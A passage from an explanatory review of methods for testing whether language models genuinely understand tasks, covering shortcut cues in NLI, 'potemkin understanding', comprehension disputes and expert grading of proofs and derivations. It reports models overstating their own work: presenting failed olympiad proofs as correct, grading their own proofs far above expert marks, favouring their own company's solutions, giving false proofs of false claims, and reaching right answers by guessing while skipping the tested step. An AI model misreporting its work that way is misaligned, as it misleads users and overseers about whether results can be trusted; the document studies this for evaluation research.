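2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and the program merges near-duplicates.
3. The program keeps patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part, then selects the ten best. On MNLI it started with 625 candidates.
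4. It looks at training items where the pattern is present but points to the wrong label. The pattern stays on the list only if the tested model predicts the cue's label more often there than on items without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o edits items to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen labels the edited item without seeing the intended answer.
6. If the tested model's average probability for the cue's label falls by more than three percentage points, and the fall is statistically significant, the model counts as relying on the cue.

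BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing word overlap lowered the probability BERT assigned to "entailment" by 11 to 15 points, depending on how the pattern defined overlap. Removing negation from hypotheses lowered the probability it assigned to "contradiction" by 8 points.

These effects may be overestimated. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that five had not strictly preserved the label, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". Even a perfect model would change its answer on such items, so if one in ten edits had this fault, the average probability it gave the original label could fall by as much as 10 points. BERT's fell by less than 10 points for four of the nine patterns. Faulty edits can't fully explain the results, though, because the same edits hardly affected RoBERTa on three of the patterns that BERT relied on.

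Ravuru and Srivastava also argue that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. Their example from MNLI is a pattern with "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Of the ten patterns, it had the strongest link to its label, but it failed the check for both models. However, that check used only 27 items, and BERT's average drop of 7 points was close to its drop for negation, so a larger sample might have confirmed the pattern.

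Their results on film reviews support the argument better. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" strongly predicted the label, but removing the words while keeping the sentiment had no significant effect for any of the 13 patterns they could test. BERT evidently inferred the sentiment from the rest of the review.

The method finds only patterns that can be written as a line of code, so it would miss a cue such as tone. It also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

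### Stating in advance what a reader should use

*Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (2022) starts from the intended solution rather than a suspected shortcut. It defines a system as having human-level competence at a task if the system answers correctly, relies mainly on information that a competent person would find relevant, and continues to do so when the items change in ways that would not cause such a person difficulty.

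The study applies this to two reading skills. To answer "Which film came out earlier, *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu*?", a reader has to find both release dates and use the word "earlier" to choose between them, so replacing "earlier" with "later" should reverse the answer. For questions about whom a pronoun refers to, the researchers added a sentence that made someone else the answer and left the original name in the passage. A model that picks the most frequent name could not get both versions right.

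| Model | Comparison: original, edited | Pronouns: original, edited | Comparison with new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4, 98.9 | 92.0, 70.7 | 77.2 |
| BERT-base | 98.4, 91.8 | 82.5, 39.2 | 58.1 |

The scores are F1 scores, which here measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Both models seemed to use the comparison word as intended until the edits used opposites that had not appeared in training. The sample of comparison questions contained only six comparison words, and the models had apparently learned how to handle those words without learning to compare in general.

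The study also used two methods that estimate how much each word contributes to an answer. One showed larger models relying more on the expected words, while the other tended to show the opposite, so the edits are more trustworthy evidence. There is still some doubt about the pronoun results, because the added sentences may have made the passages harder. In the contrast sets, people also scored almost seven points lower on edited items from the same dataset, Quoref.

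### Ruling out other explanations for a failure

An edited item may be unnatural or have the wrong label. Researchers should check the labels by giving the edited items to qualified people who don't know the intended answers, and set aside any items on which they disagree. Three linguists who were unfamiliar with HANS averaged 97% on it, so its labels are mostly sound. Crowd workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so the sentences are harder than usual. For example, most readers will need to read "The senators paid in the office danced" twice.

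To check whether odd sentences alone cause the failures, researchers can include equally odd items on which the cue gives the right answer. HANS does this with the half of its items labeled entailment, where BERT scored at least 95% for each heuristic.

Accuracy can also fall because the model has rarely or never seen the kind of input it is given. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, rewrote SNLI items in three ways meant to preserve their meaning. The edits replaced formal words with slang ("friend" with "homie"), replaced words with emoji, or added an expression such as "no cap" or "deadass" to the hypothesis.

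| Model | Original | Slang | Emoji | Added expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 89.1% | 88.0% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.1% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.9% | 87.3% | 83.0% | 86.3% |

ELECTRA, a small model trained on SNLI, lost eight or nine points on items with emoji and on items with added expressions, but for different reasons. Its vocabulary has no emoji, so it converted them to a marker for unknown symbols, and the meaning of the words they replaced was lost before the model could process it. This marker appeared in 93.6% of the emoji items. The added expressions were in its vocabulary but not in its NLI training data, and it often treated them as signs of contradiction.

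Aluguvelly tested these explanations by trying a remedy for each. Turning emoji back into words before the model saw them raised accuracy to 88.7%, while training on informal text raised it only to 84.7%. For the added expressions, training worked better; accuracy was 89.4% with training and 82.4% when a filter deleted the expressions. Replacing words with emoji removes some distinctions, since one emoji can stand for "man", "boy" or "guy". Those distinctions can't have mattered much, because accuracy almost fully recovered even though the conversion back always chose the same word for each emoji.

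Neither failure alone shows that ELECTRA had used a shortcut on the original items. Researchers should first check how the model encodes the edited text and whether it can handle the new words in simple items. They should also compare the edit with an irrelevant one of similar length and strangeness.

People also take shortcuts when they read. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin, although the sentence does not say so. Comparisons between people and models should therefore consider the direction of errors as well as their number. On HANS, crowd workers were right on 75% of entailed items and 77% of non-entailed ones, while BERT averaged 97% and 12%. The workers made many mistakes, but at similar rates on both kinds of item, so their errors show no general habit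 of answering "entailment" when the words match.

That result comes only from attentive readers, because McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of their 200 participants for missing at least one of ten very easy control items. The excluded participants spent about half as long on each item as the rest. Some of them may well have skimmed the sentences and matched words, as BERT seems to have done.

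## Comparing what a model can explain with what it can do

A person who understands what a haiku is can usually define it, recognise one, write one and later agree that their own poem is a haiku. Consistency tests check whether a model can do the same by keeping the concept fixed and changing the task. If the model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and some of these tests can reveal this without gold labels.

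*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and it correctly answered that they didn't when asked about them. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, facades built to look like real settlements.

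### Why an exam can be valid for people and not for models

A few exam questions can test whether a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question is enough to expose the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. Let *X* be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives each string a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is *f\**, and *F*ₕ is the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of questions with this property:

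if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f\**.

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation, *f\**. But a model's interpretation comes from a different set, *F*ₗ, and may match *f\** on every keystone question but differ elsewhere, which is called potemkin understanding.

Suppose 5-8-5 is the only mistake people make about haiku, and a model accepts the correct definition but also accepts poems with the wrong number of syllables.

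| Interpretation | Definition: "5-7-5" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who is mistaken | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For people, the definition question is a keystone by itself, because a correct answer is enough to show that they understand the concept. The model also answers it correctly, but it would fail the question about the 5-8-5 poem, which an examiner testing only people would not need to include.

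Mancoridis and colleagues point out that keystones are valid for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ. This condition is stronger than necessary. Even if models had misunderstandings that no person has, the exam would still work if each of those misunderstandings led to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. Whether exams designed for people fail for models is therefore an empirical question.

### From defining a concept to using it

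In the first experiment, seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, nine came from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% of them correct. They then looked at how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly, in three tasks:

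- Classifying: deciding whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
- Generating: writing an instance that also meets certain constraints, such as including the word "gravity".
- Editing: changing an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one.

The source of the labels varied by subject. For literary techniques, the researchers graded the generated and edited texts. For game theory, economics PhD students wrote the examples to classify, and programs checked the models' own examples and edits. For the biases, psychologists who were hired online labelled Reddit posts and the models' responses by majority vote.

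The published failure rates are 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that 1 corresponds to chance, because a model that guesses gets half of the items wrong. The 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

The other two figures are ordinary error rates, although at least one critic has halved them as well. The paper describes doubling only for classification, and the reported results confirm this. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash has a generation rate of 1.00 in game theory with a standard error of zero, so it must have failed every item.

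This table gives average error rates for the seven models, with the classification figures halved.

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The subjects differ so much that the overall rates depend on the mix of items. Game theory accounted for 630 of the 791 edits, and without that imbalance the editing rate would be about 35%.

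Some failures may also have little to do with understanding the concept. One game theory task asked for a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and sometimes no repeated numbers. Even an economist who understood Pareto optimality might need several attempts to build one. For the biases, the models did worst at classifying, where the labels are least certain. For example, three psychologists had to decide whether a man showed "naive cynicism" in a worried post about how closely his girlfriend guards her phone, and competent readers could easily disagree.

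### Would people show the same gap?

The experiment had no human baseline. This matters more here than in most studies, because a question asking for a definition is a keystone only if people who answer it correctly also interpret the concept correctly. Some students memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them. If this is common, these questions are not keystones by the paper's own definition, and a model that fails in the same way is misunderstanding the concept as some humans do.

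Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and give examples. The ABAB case is convincing, but they selected the examples to make this point. A better test would give the same tasks, with the same constraints, to people who had defined the concepts correctly.

They also considered the objection that one definition is a weak keystone. In a simulation, they required a model to give the definition and classify several examples correctly, then checked its answers to ten more questions. Making the keystone longer improved the results only modestly, which suggests that the gap is not just a result of asking too little at the start. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered the ten further questions correctly. If that means all ten, a model with 95% accuracy on each question would pass only about 60% of the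 time.

These objections don't undermine the more practical conclusion. Whether or not the same is true of some people, a correct definition from these models was poor evidence that they would use the concept correctly.

### Models that reject their own examples

A model with a consistent but wrong idea of a haiku would write 5-8-5 poems and accept them as haiku. To distinguish such a model from one with no stable idea of the concept, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate prompt, they showed each model its own text and asked whether it was an instance of the concept.

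The incoherence score is the share of verdicts that contradict the original request, doubled so that random verdicts would average 1. The average score was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The table compares the incoherence scores with scores from a second test, also doubled, in which the models graded their own answers.

| Model | Incoherence | Self-grading failures |
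|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.03 | 0.66 |

Two of the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were the most coherent. But their self-grading scores remained high, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on that test than DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first. R1 was also no better than V3 at generating examples and was worse at editing them, with a failure rate of 0.52 compared with 0.36 for V3.

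Coherence is different from competence. Gemini failed every game theory generation task in the first experiment but contradicted only 8% of its own game theory examples. Claude failed 22% of those generation tasks but contradicted 52% of its examples. The constraints in the first experiment may explain part of this difference. Claude's 52% could also come from a default answer, since half of the items are non-examples and a judge that always answered "yes" would get all of those wrong.

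The results also raise a problem for the formal argument, which assigns each model a single interpretation *f*. A model that writes an example and then rejects it does not seem to have a single interpretation.

### Is the self-grading score a lower bound?

The second test works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exam questions. The test continues only if the answer is right.
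2. The model writes five more questions about the same concept and answers them.
3. It rewrites each answer to include a subtle error.
4. In separate prompts, it grades the original and altered answers. A verdict counts as a failure if it rejects an original answer or accepts an altered one.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the rate measured by this test is a lower bound on how often potemkin understanding occurs. If the model rejects its original answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and either error reveals a misunderstanding. If it accepts a wrong original answer, it has made two mistakes, and the test counts neither.

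The paper's own example shows what happens when the judge is wrong. Claude wrote a question about two people, where one's great-grandfather on the father's side was the brother of the other's great-grandfather on the mother's side. It correctly answered that the two are third cousins, because they share great-great-grandparents. When Claude graded this answer, it disagreed, so the test counts a failure even though the answer was correct.

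The score is therefore not a lower bound on the share of questions a model gets wrong, which the first experiment measured. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly but, when grading its answers, rejects a fifth of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. The test would count 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 23% of the original answers as failures, when only 10% were wrong. The argument supports only the broader claim that the model made at least one mistake in answering or grading.

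Even the broader claim is doubtful for the altered answers. If the rewriting leaves an answer correct, a judge that rightly accepts it still counts as failing. A judge that misses a deliberately subtle error may have overlooked it rather than misunderstood the concept. Llama would score 0.82 if it accepted every original answer and missed 82% of the planted errors. The published scores combine original and altered answers, so it is unclear from them how much of the failure comes from each.

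The average score of 0.62 is also doubled, so 31% of answers received unexpected verdicts. That is a lot of disagreement for a model grading itself. But the score measures how reliably a model answers, plants errors and finds them, which depends only partly on understanding the concept.

### Consistency in later models

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the define-then-use experiment on later models. The closest follow-up is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which shares a researcher with the original study. Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote texts meant to have a given property and then judged whether the texts had it. The 12 tests covered 491 concepts. To compare tests with different numbers of options, Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected the agreement rates for chance, as Cohen's kappa does.

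On average, the models scored 0.89 when judging their own valid examples and 0.67 when judging their own invalid ones. With two possible verdicts, one minus this score is equivalent to the doubled score from 2025, so the average incoherence across valid and invalid examples was again 0.22. The match may well be a coincidence, because the models and concepts were different. GPT-4o had the highest incoherence in the 2025 study but came close to perfect agreement on several tests of this kind in 2026, so the choice of concepts and prompts evidently matters a lot.

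Other tests remained difficult. In one, a model changed a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered the new question. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with a standard error of 0.16, which is indistinguishable from chance. Some of these failures could come from the first step, because if the model accidentally left a correct option in place, it would be right to choose that option later.

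Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared consistency with a catalogue of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. But this association comes from comparing at most ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The association also weakened substantially without one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then judges it. Models that accept incomplete reasoning might also leave out safety warnings, so the association is weak evidence that consistency in general is harmful.

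*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) provides better evidence that consistent answers can be wrong. The study tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions and variants of them, such as paraphrases or versions with the options reordered, and scored consistency from 0 to 1. Of 2,014 wrong results, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in most of those the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

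Highly consistent results were still more reliable, with only 5.8% wrong compared with 34% of the others. Most errors were in the consistent group because it contained about 90% of all results. The two models also shared 159 consistent errors, whereas independent failures would produce about 45 shared errors of any kind. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparing models does not catch such errors. However, a mistake in the answer key would also make both models appear wrong, so experts should recheck the shared errors first.

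### When a reminder closes part of the gap

A model may also have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested this with questions about what characters in short stories know and do. For example, a shopper in a story might pick up a sealed carton of spoiled milk. The model would answer one question about whether she knows the milk is spoiled and another about what she will do next.

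On the SimpleToM benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. The behaviour questions had two options, so the model scored well below chance and must have been systematically choosing the wrong one. When the prompt reminded the model of the character's mental state, its behaviour score rose to 63.2%. A little extra training on related questions, combined with the reminder, raised it to 69.7%.

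At least part of the gap therefore arose because the model did not use an answer it could already give. Showing Llama a solved example raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. On another benchmark, the gap almost disappeared. All three models in the study were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

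### Do models understand simple sentences?

How models are questioned is also central to a dispute about whether they understand simple sentences. The dispute had two rounds, each about a different study, and some critics took part in both.

In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, and concluded that the models could not tell and tended to say "yes". In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues objected that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) similarly argues that such extra demands make a model's errors hard to interpret.

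Hu and colleagues instead paired each sentence with a near-copy that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. The models did almost perfectly on every construction except sentences with several nested clauses, where people were also slightly below chance. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the exact prompt that people had seen, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outperformed people, while two older models stayed near chance.

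Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued in *Reply to Hu et al* that this held people and models to different standards. They have a point about the probabilities, since choosing the better of two sentences is easier than judging one alone, but their objection does not apply to the results with the same prompt.

In the second round, Dentella, Günther and colleagues used comprehension questions instead of questions about grammar (*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, first posted in 2023, final version 2024). In one of the 40 questions, the text states that John deceived Mary and that Lucy "was deceived by Mary", and the model has to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. They asked seven models each question three times with no limit on answer length and three times with an instruction to answer in one word. They also tested 400 people.

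The models as a group performed at chance, although GPT-4 got 83% right. People got about 90% right and changed their answers less often than the models did. Models did better when asked for one-word answers, partly because their longer answers were often contradictory. In one question, John had read to himself, Anthony and Franck, and the models had to say whether Franck had been read to. Google's Gemini replied that it was impossible to say without more information, for example about the reading material, which is hard to explain as a reasonable alternative reading of the question.

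Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, repeated the test with 120 people. Those who could reread the sentences got 85% right, and those who could not got 73%. GPT-4 got 81% when giving one-word answers. The researchers consider the condition without rereading more natural. But a model has the whole text available when it processes the question, so people who can reread are the fairer comparison, and they did slightly better than GPT-4.

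Goldberg and colleagues' other objections are stronger. About 40% of the questions concerned actions that people often return, such as kissing. If Mary kissed Alice, the expected answer to "Was Mary kissed?" is "no", but a reader might reasonably assume that Alice kissed her back. People also made more errors on these questions. Goldberg and colleagues also regraded the models' longer answers and judged that Dentella and colleagues had scored a quarter of them too harshly or incorrectly.

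The way the questions were asked made the clearest difference for Llama 2 70B. Its written answers were right 66% of the time, but when Goldberg and colleagues compared the probabilities it assigned to the right and wrong answers, the right one was more probable for every question. A general preference for "yes" or "no" can't explain this, because each was correct for half of the questions. The model therefore had information that its written answers often didn't reflect. By 2025, the best models could also write the correct answers, and OpenAI's o1 got every question right.

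## Having experts grade how a correct answer was reached

A model can answer correctly and consistently without having worked anything out. It may have guessed, tried numbers until one fitted, or recalled a formula that the question asked it to derive. All of these count as successes in a benchmark score, and researchers who read only the wrong answers will miss them. To catch them, someone who could solve the problem has to grade the working in the correct answers too.

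### Olympiad proofs in 2025

By early 2025, leading models did about as well as top human contestants on AIME, an American school mathematics competition that marks only the final number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models four attempts at each of the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs. The four graders had all been on national olympiad teams or reached the last stage of selection. Two of them independently marked each solution out of seven, with partial credit for real progress, for a maximum of 42 across the six problems.

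An updated DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average of 12.6, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.3), o3 (9.1) and o4-mini (8.0). The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 attempts earned full marks. Flawed logic was the most common fault. Models also generalized from a few small cases without proving that the pattern always held, an approach that often produces the right number in a competition like AIME. The models almost always presented their solutions as correct, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem.

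USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the gap between the two scores comes from both the difficulty and the grading of proofs.

Language models were poor substitutes for the expert graders. The experts gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points, while o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5. o4-mini's marks were closer to the experts', but it was biased towards solutions by OpenAI's models, including its own.

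The best models closed the gap within a year. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) compares scores on recent final-answer competitions with scores for proofs on the 2026 USAMO:

| Model | Final answers | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were only four points apart on final answers but 48 points apart on proofs. The final-answer column includes problems chosen because earlier models had failed them, so a higher score for proofs does not mean that proofs are easier. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also marks full solutions, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points in 2025. A model from the Chinese company RedNote achieved the first perfect AI score in July 2026, as Chen (2026) reported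 in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

Models took longer to stop falsely claiming success. *Beyond Benchmarks* asked them to prove research claims altered to be false. GPT-5.5 avoided giving a false proof 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%.

### Right answers that skip the tested step

Grading the final answer and the working on the same problem gives a cleaner comparison. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics, physics and chemistry in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looking for a kind of shortcut they call solution hacking.

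For a question *q*, let *C*(*q*) be the ability it is meant to test and *M*(*q*) the set of methods that experts accept as ways of using that ability. A solution is a hack if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces *C*(*q*) with a method outside *M*(*q*). Since *M*(*q*) can include methods that the question's author never considered, an unusual solution is not automatically a hack. Graders apply the definition by asking three questions:

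1. Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the question is meant to test? Guessing an incidental value does not count.
2. Does it bypass the tested ability, or is it another legitimate way of using it?
3. Does the working establish the answer, or does it only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can count as clean in one solution and not in another. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a metal salt. It used the data to derive an equation linking the masses of the two parts of the salt, tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to rule out other candidates. Ren and colleagues count this solution as clean.

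In another problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulphate and checked that thallium makes up 81% of its mass, as the question required. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). Both models tested a candidate, but this one used the data only to confirm a guess, so its solution counts as a hack.

The model's approach to one physics question is harder to defend. It had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope with no natural length. It got stuck on the forces, wrote that it had seen this before and that the shape was a parabola, then added a two-line justification. The answer was right, but the question was meant to test the derivation.

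Checking a solution for mistakes can miss a shortcut, because a correctly executed numerical search contains no wrong step. When Ren and colleagues tested a checker that looked for errors in each step, it passed 15% of the correct answers reached by shortcut and flagged 53% of those reached legitimately.

### Labels from experts and from a panel of models

Ren and colleagues collected 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, split almost equally between the three subjects. An AI judge had already flagged 107 of them as shortcuts. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field then labelled the solutions, one expert per solution, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each expert later reviewed their own labels.

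The experts judged 35% of the solutions to be shortcuts, including 46% of those in mathematics, 33% in chemistry and 27% in physics. The researchers had deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so these figures are not estimates of how common shortcuts are.

They built a panel from the same three models to label thousands more solutions, and adjusted its instructions on 180 of the expert-labelled ones. A solution counts as a shortcut if a majority of the panel flags it. No model grades its own solutions, so when one of the three wrote the solution, the other two must both flag it. The panel's input includes neither the reference answer nor whether the solution is correct.

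The published counts cover 293 of the 300 solutions:

| | Expert: shortcut | Expert: clean |
|---|---|---|
| Panel: shortcut | 63 | 32 |
| Panel: clean | 40 | 158 |

The panel agreed with the experts on 75% of the solutions (κ of about 0.45). Calling every solution clean would have produced 65% agreement. The panel found 61% of the shortcuts the experts identified (its recall).

A grader who cannot redo the work in a solution has to rely on how convincing it looks, and can miss errors that an expert would catch. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An early version of the judge accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1867.

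### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

To combine the two kinds of grading, Ren and colleagues define derivation-adjusted accuracy (DAA) as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly without a shortcut:

DAA = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers reached by shortcut).

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 44.0% of the questions correctly, and the panel flagged 8.2% of those correct answers. Its DAA is therefore 44.0% × 0.918 = 40.4%. GPT-4.1 answered 10.1% correctly, and the panel flagged 44.1% of those, so its DAA is 5.7%.

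The table gives the results for all eleven models on contest problems and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard specialist questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged as shortcuts | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
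| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment changes the order at the top. GPT-5.5 falls from first place to third, behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini, which had been fifth.

Ren and colleagues conclude that the share of correct answers reached by shortcut grows steeply as models get weaker. This conclusion depends mostly on the last two rows. GPT-5.2 was less than half as accurate as GPT-5.5, but the panel flagged a slightly smaller share of GPT-5.2's correct answers. GPT-4.1's 44.1% comes from only about 32 correct answers, so a rough 95% interval runs from 27% to 61%.

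The weaker models took more shortcuts overall, but most of these led to wrong answers. The panel flagged 60% of GPT-4.1's solutions, and only 7% of the flagged ones were correct. Claude Opus 4.7's flagged solutions were correct about 43% of the time, almost the same rate as its other solutions.

### Harder problems and newer versions

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to HLE questions. These rates include wrong answers, although the definition of a hack covers only correct ones, so they measure how often models resort to shortcuts rather than how much of each score depends on them. Also, only leading models attempted the easy problems. With only the strongest version from each family, the rates are 16.1% on contest problems and 26.3% on HLE questions, still much higher than on the easy problems.

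Difficulty alone does not explain the rate, which was 42% on HLE's mathematics questions and 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark whose answers are often formulas. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a formula. They also suspect that rewarding only the final answer in training encourages shortcuts, because a correct guess then gets the same reward as a derivation. They have not tested this with a training experiment.

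Newer versions mostly took fewer shortcuts. On the same 289 problems, the share of flagged solutions changed as follows:

- GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4: 49.5%, 39.1% and 37.0%.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro: 20.7%, 14.9% and 13.4%.
- Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8: 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4% and 35.2%.

Claude Opus 4.8 is the only model that reverses the trend, and it was also less accurate than Opus 4.7. A single judge from outside the family graded each series, so trends within a family are more reliable than comparisons between families.

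### What happened when shortcuts were forbidden

If a model takes a shortcut on a problem it could solve properly, telling it not to should produce more proper solutions. Ren and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on the three panel models, and allowed the models to reply that they could not solve a problem rigorously. The strictest set required the model to name its method in advance and mark each key step as derived or guessed.

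| Instructions | Accuracy | Flagged solutions | DAA | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| List of banned shortcuts | 38.3% | 10.5% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Prove that the answer is necessary | 37.6% | 9.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Grading rule, with exhaustive search allowed | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Name the method in advance | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

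Under the first three sets of restrictions, accuracy fell but DAA hardly changed. Ren and colleagues infer that the models had earned most of the lost points through shortcuts and could not replace those shortcuts with derivations.

The averages combine gains and losses. On contest mathematics, asking for proof that the answer was necessary raised DAA from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models had been taking shortcuts on some problems they could solve properly. The strictest instructions lowered Claude Opus 4.7's DAA from 41.2% to 33.0%, so it also gave up on problems that it had been solving properly. The instructions may also have led the models to write working that looked more like a derivation. The panel could not have ruled this out because it saw only the text.

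### Is the reported rate a lower bound?

Because the panel missed more shortcuts (40) than it invented (32), Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds. That does not follow for every model. If *t* is the true share of shortcuts, the panel will flag

0.61*t* + 0.17(1 − *t*)

of the solutions, since it found 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The result is lower than *t* only when *t* is above about 30%. If 100 of 1,000 solutions were shortcuts, the panel would find 61 of them and wrongly flag about 152 others, for a reported rate of 21% instead of 10%.

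Of the eleven models in the table, only GPT-4.1 had more than 30% of its correct answers flagged. With these error rates, the flagged shares for the other ten would overstate the true shares, and GPT-5.5's 21.0% would correspond to a true share of about 9%.

But the error rates clearly vary. The panel flagged only 2.2% of easy solutions and 8.2% of Gemini's correct answers, which would be impossible if it always flagged 17% of clean solutions. The rates also come from a sample with many suspicious solutions, all written by the three panel models. Flagging a panel model's solution required both of the other judges to agree, while flagging a solution from the other eight models required only two of the three judges. The looser rule catches more shortcuts but also raises more false alarms, so comparisons between the two groups favour the panel's own members.

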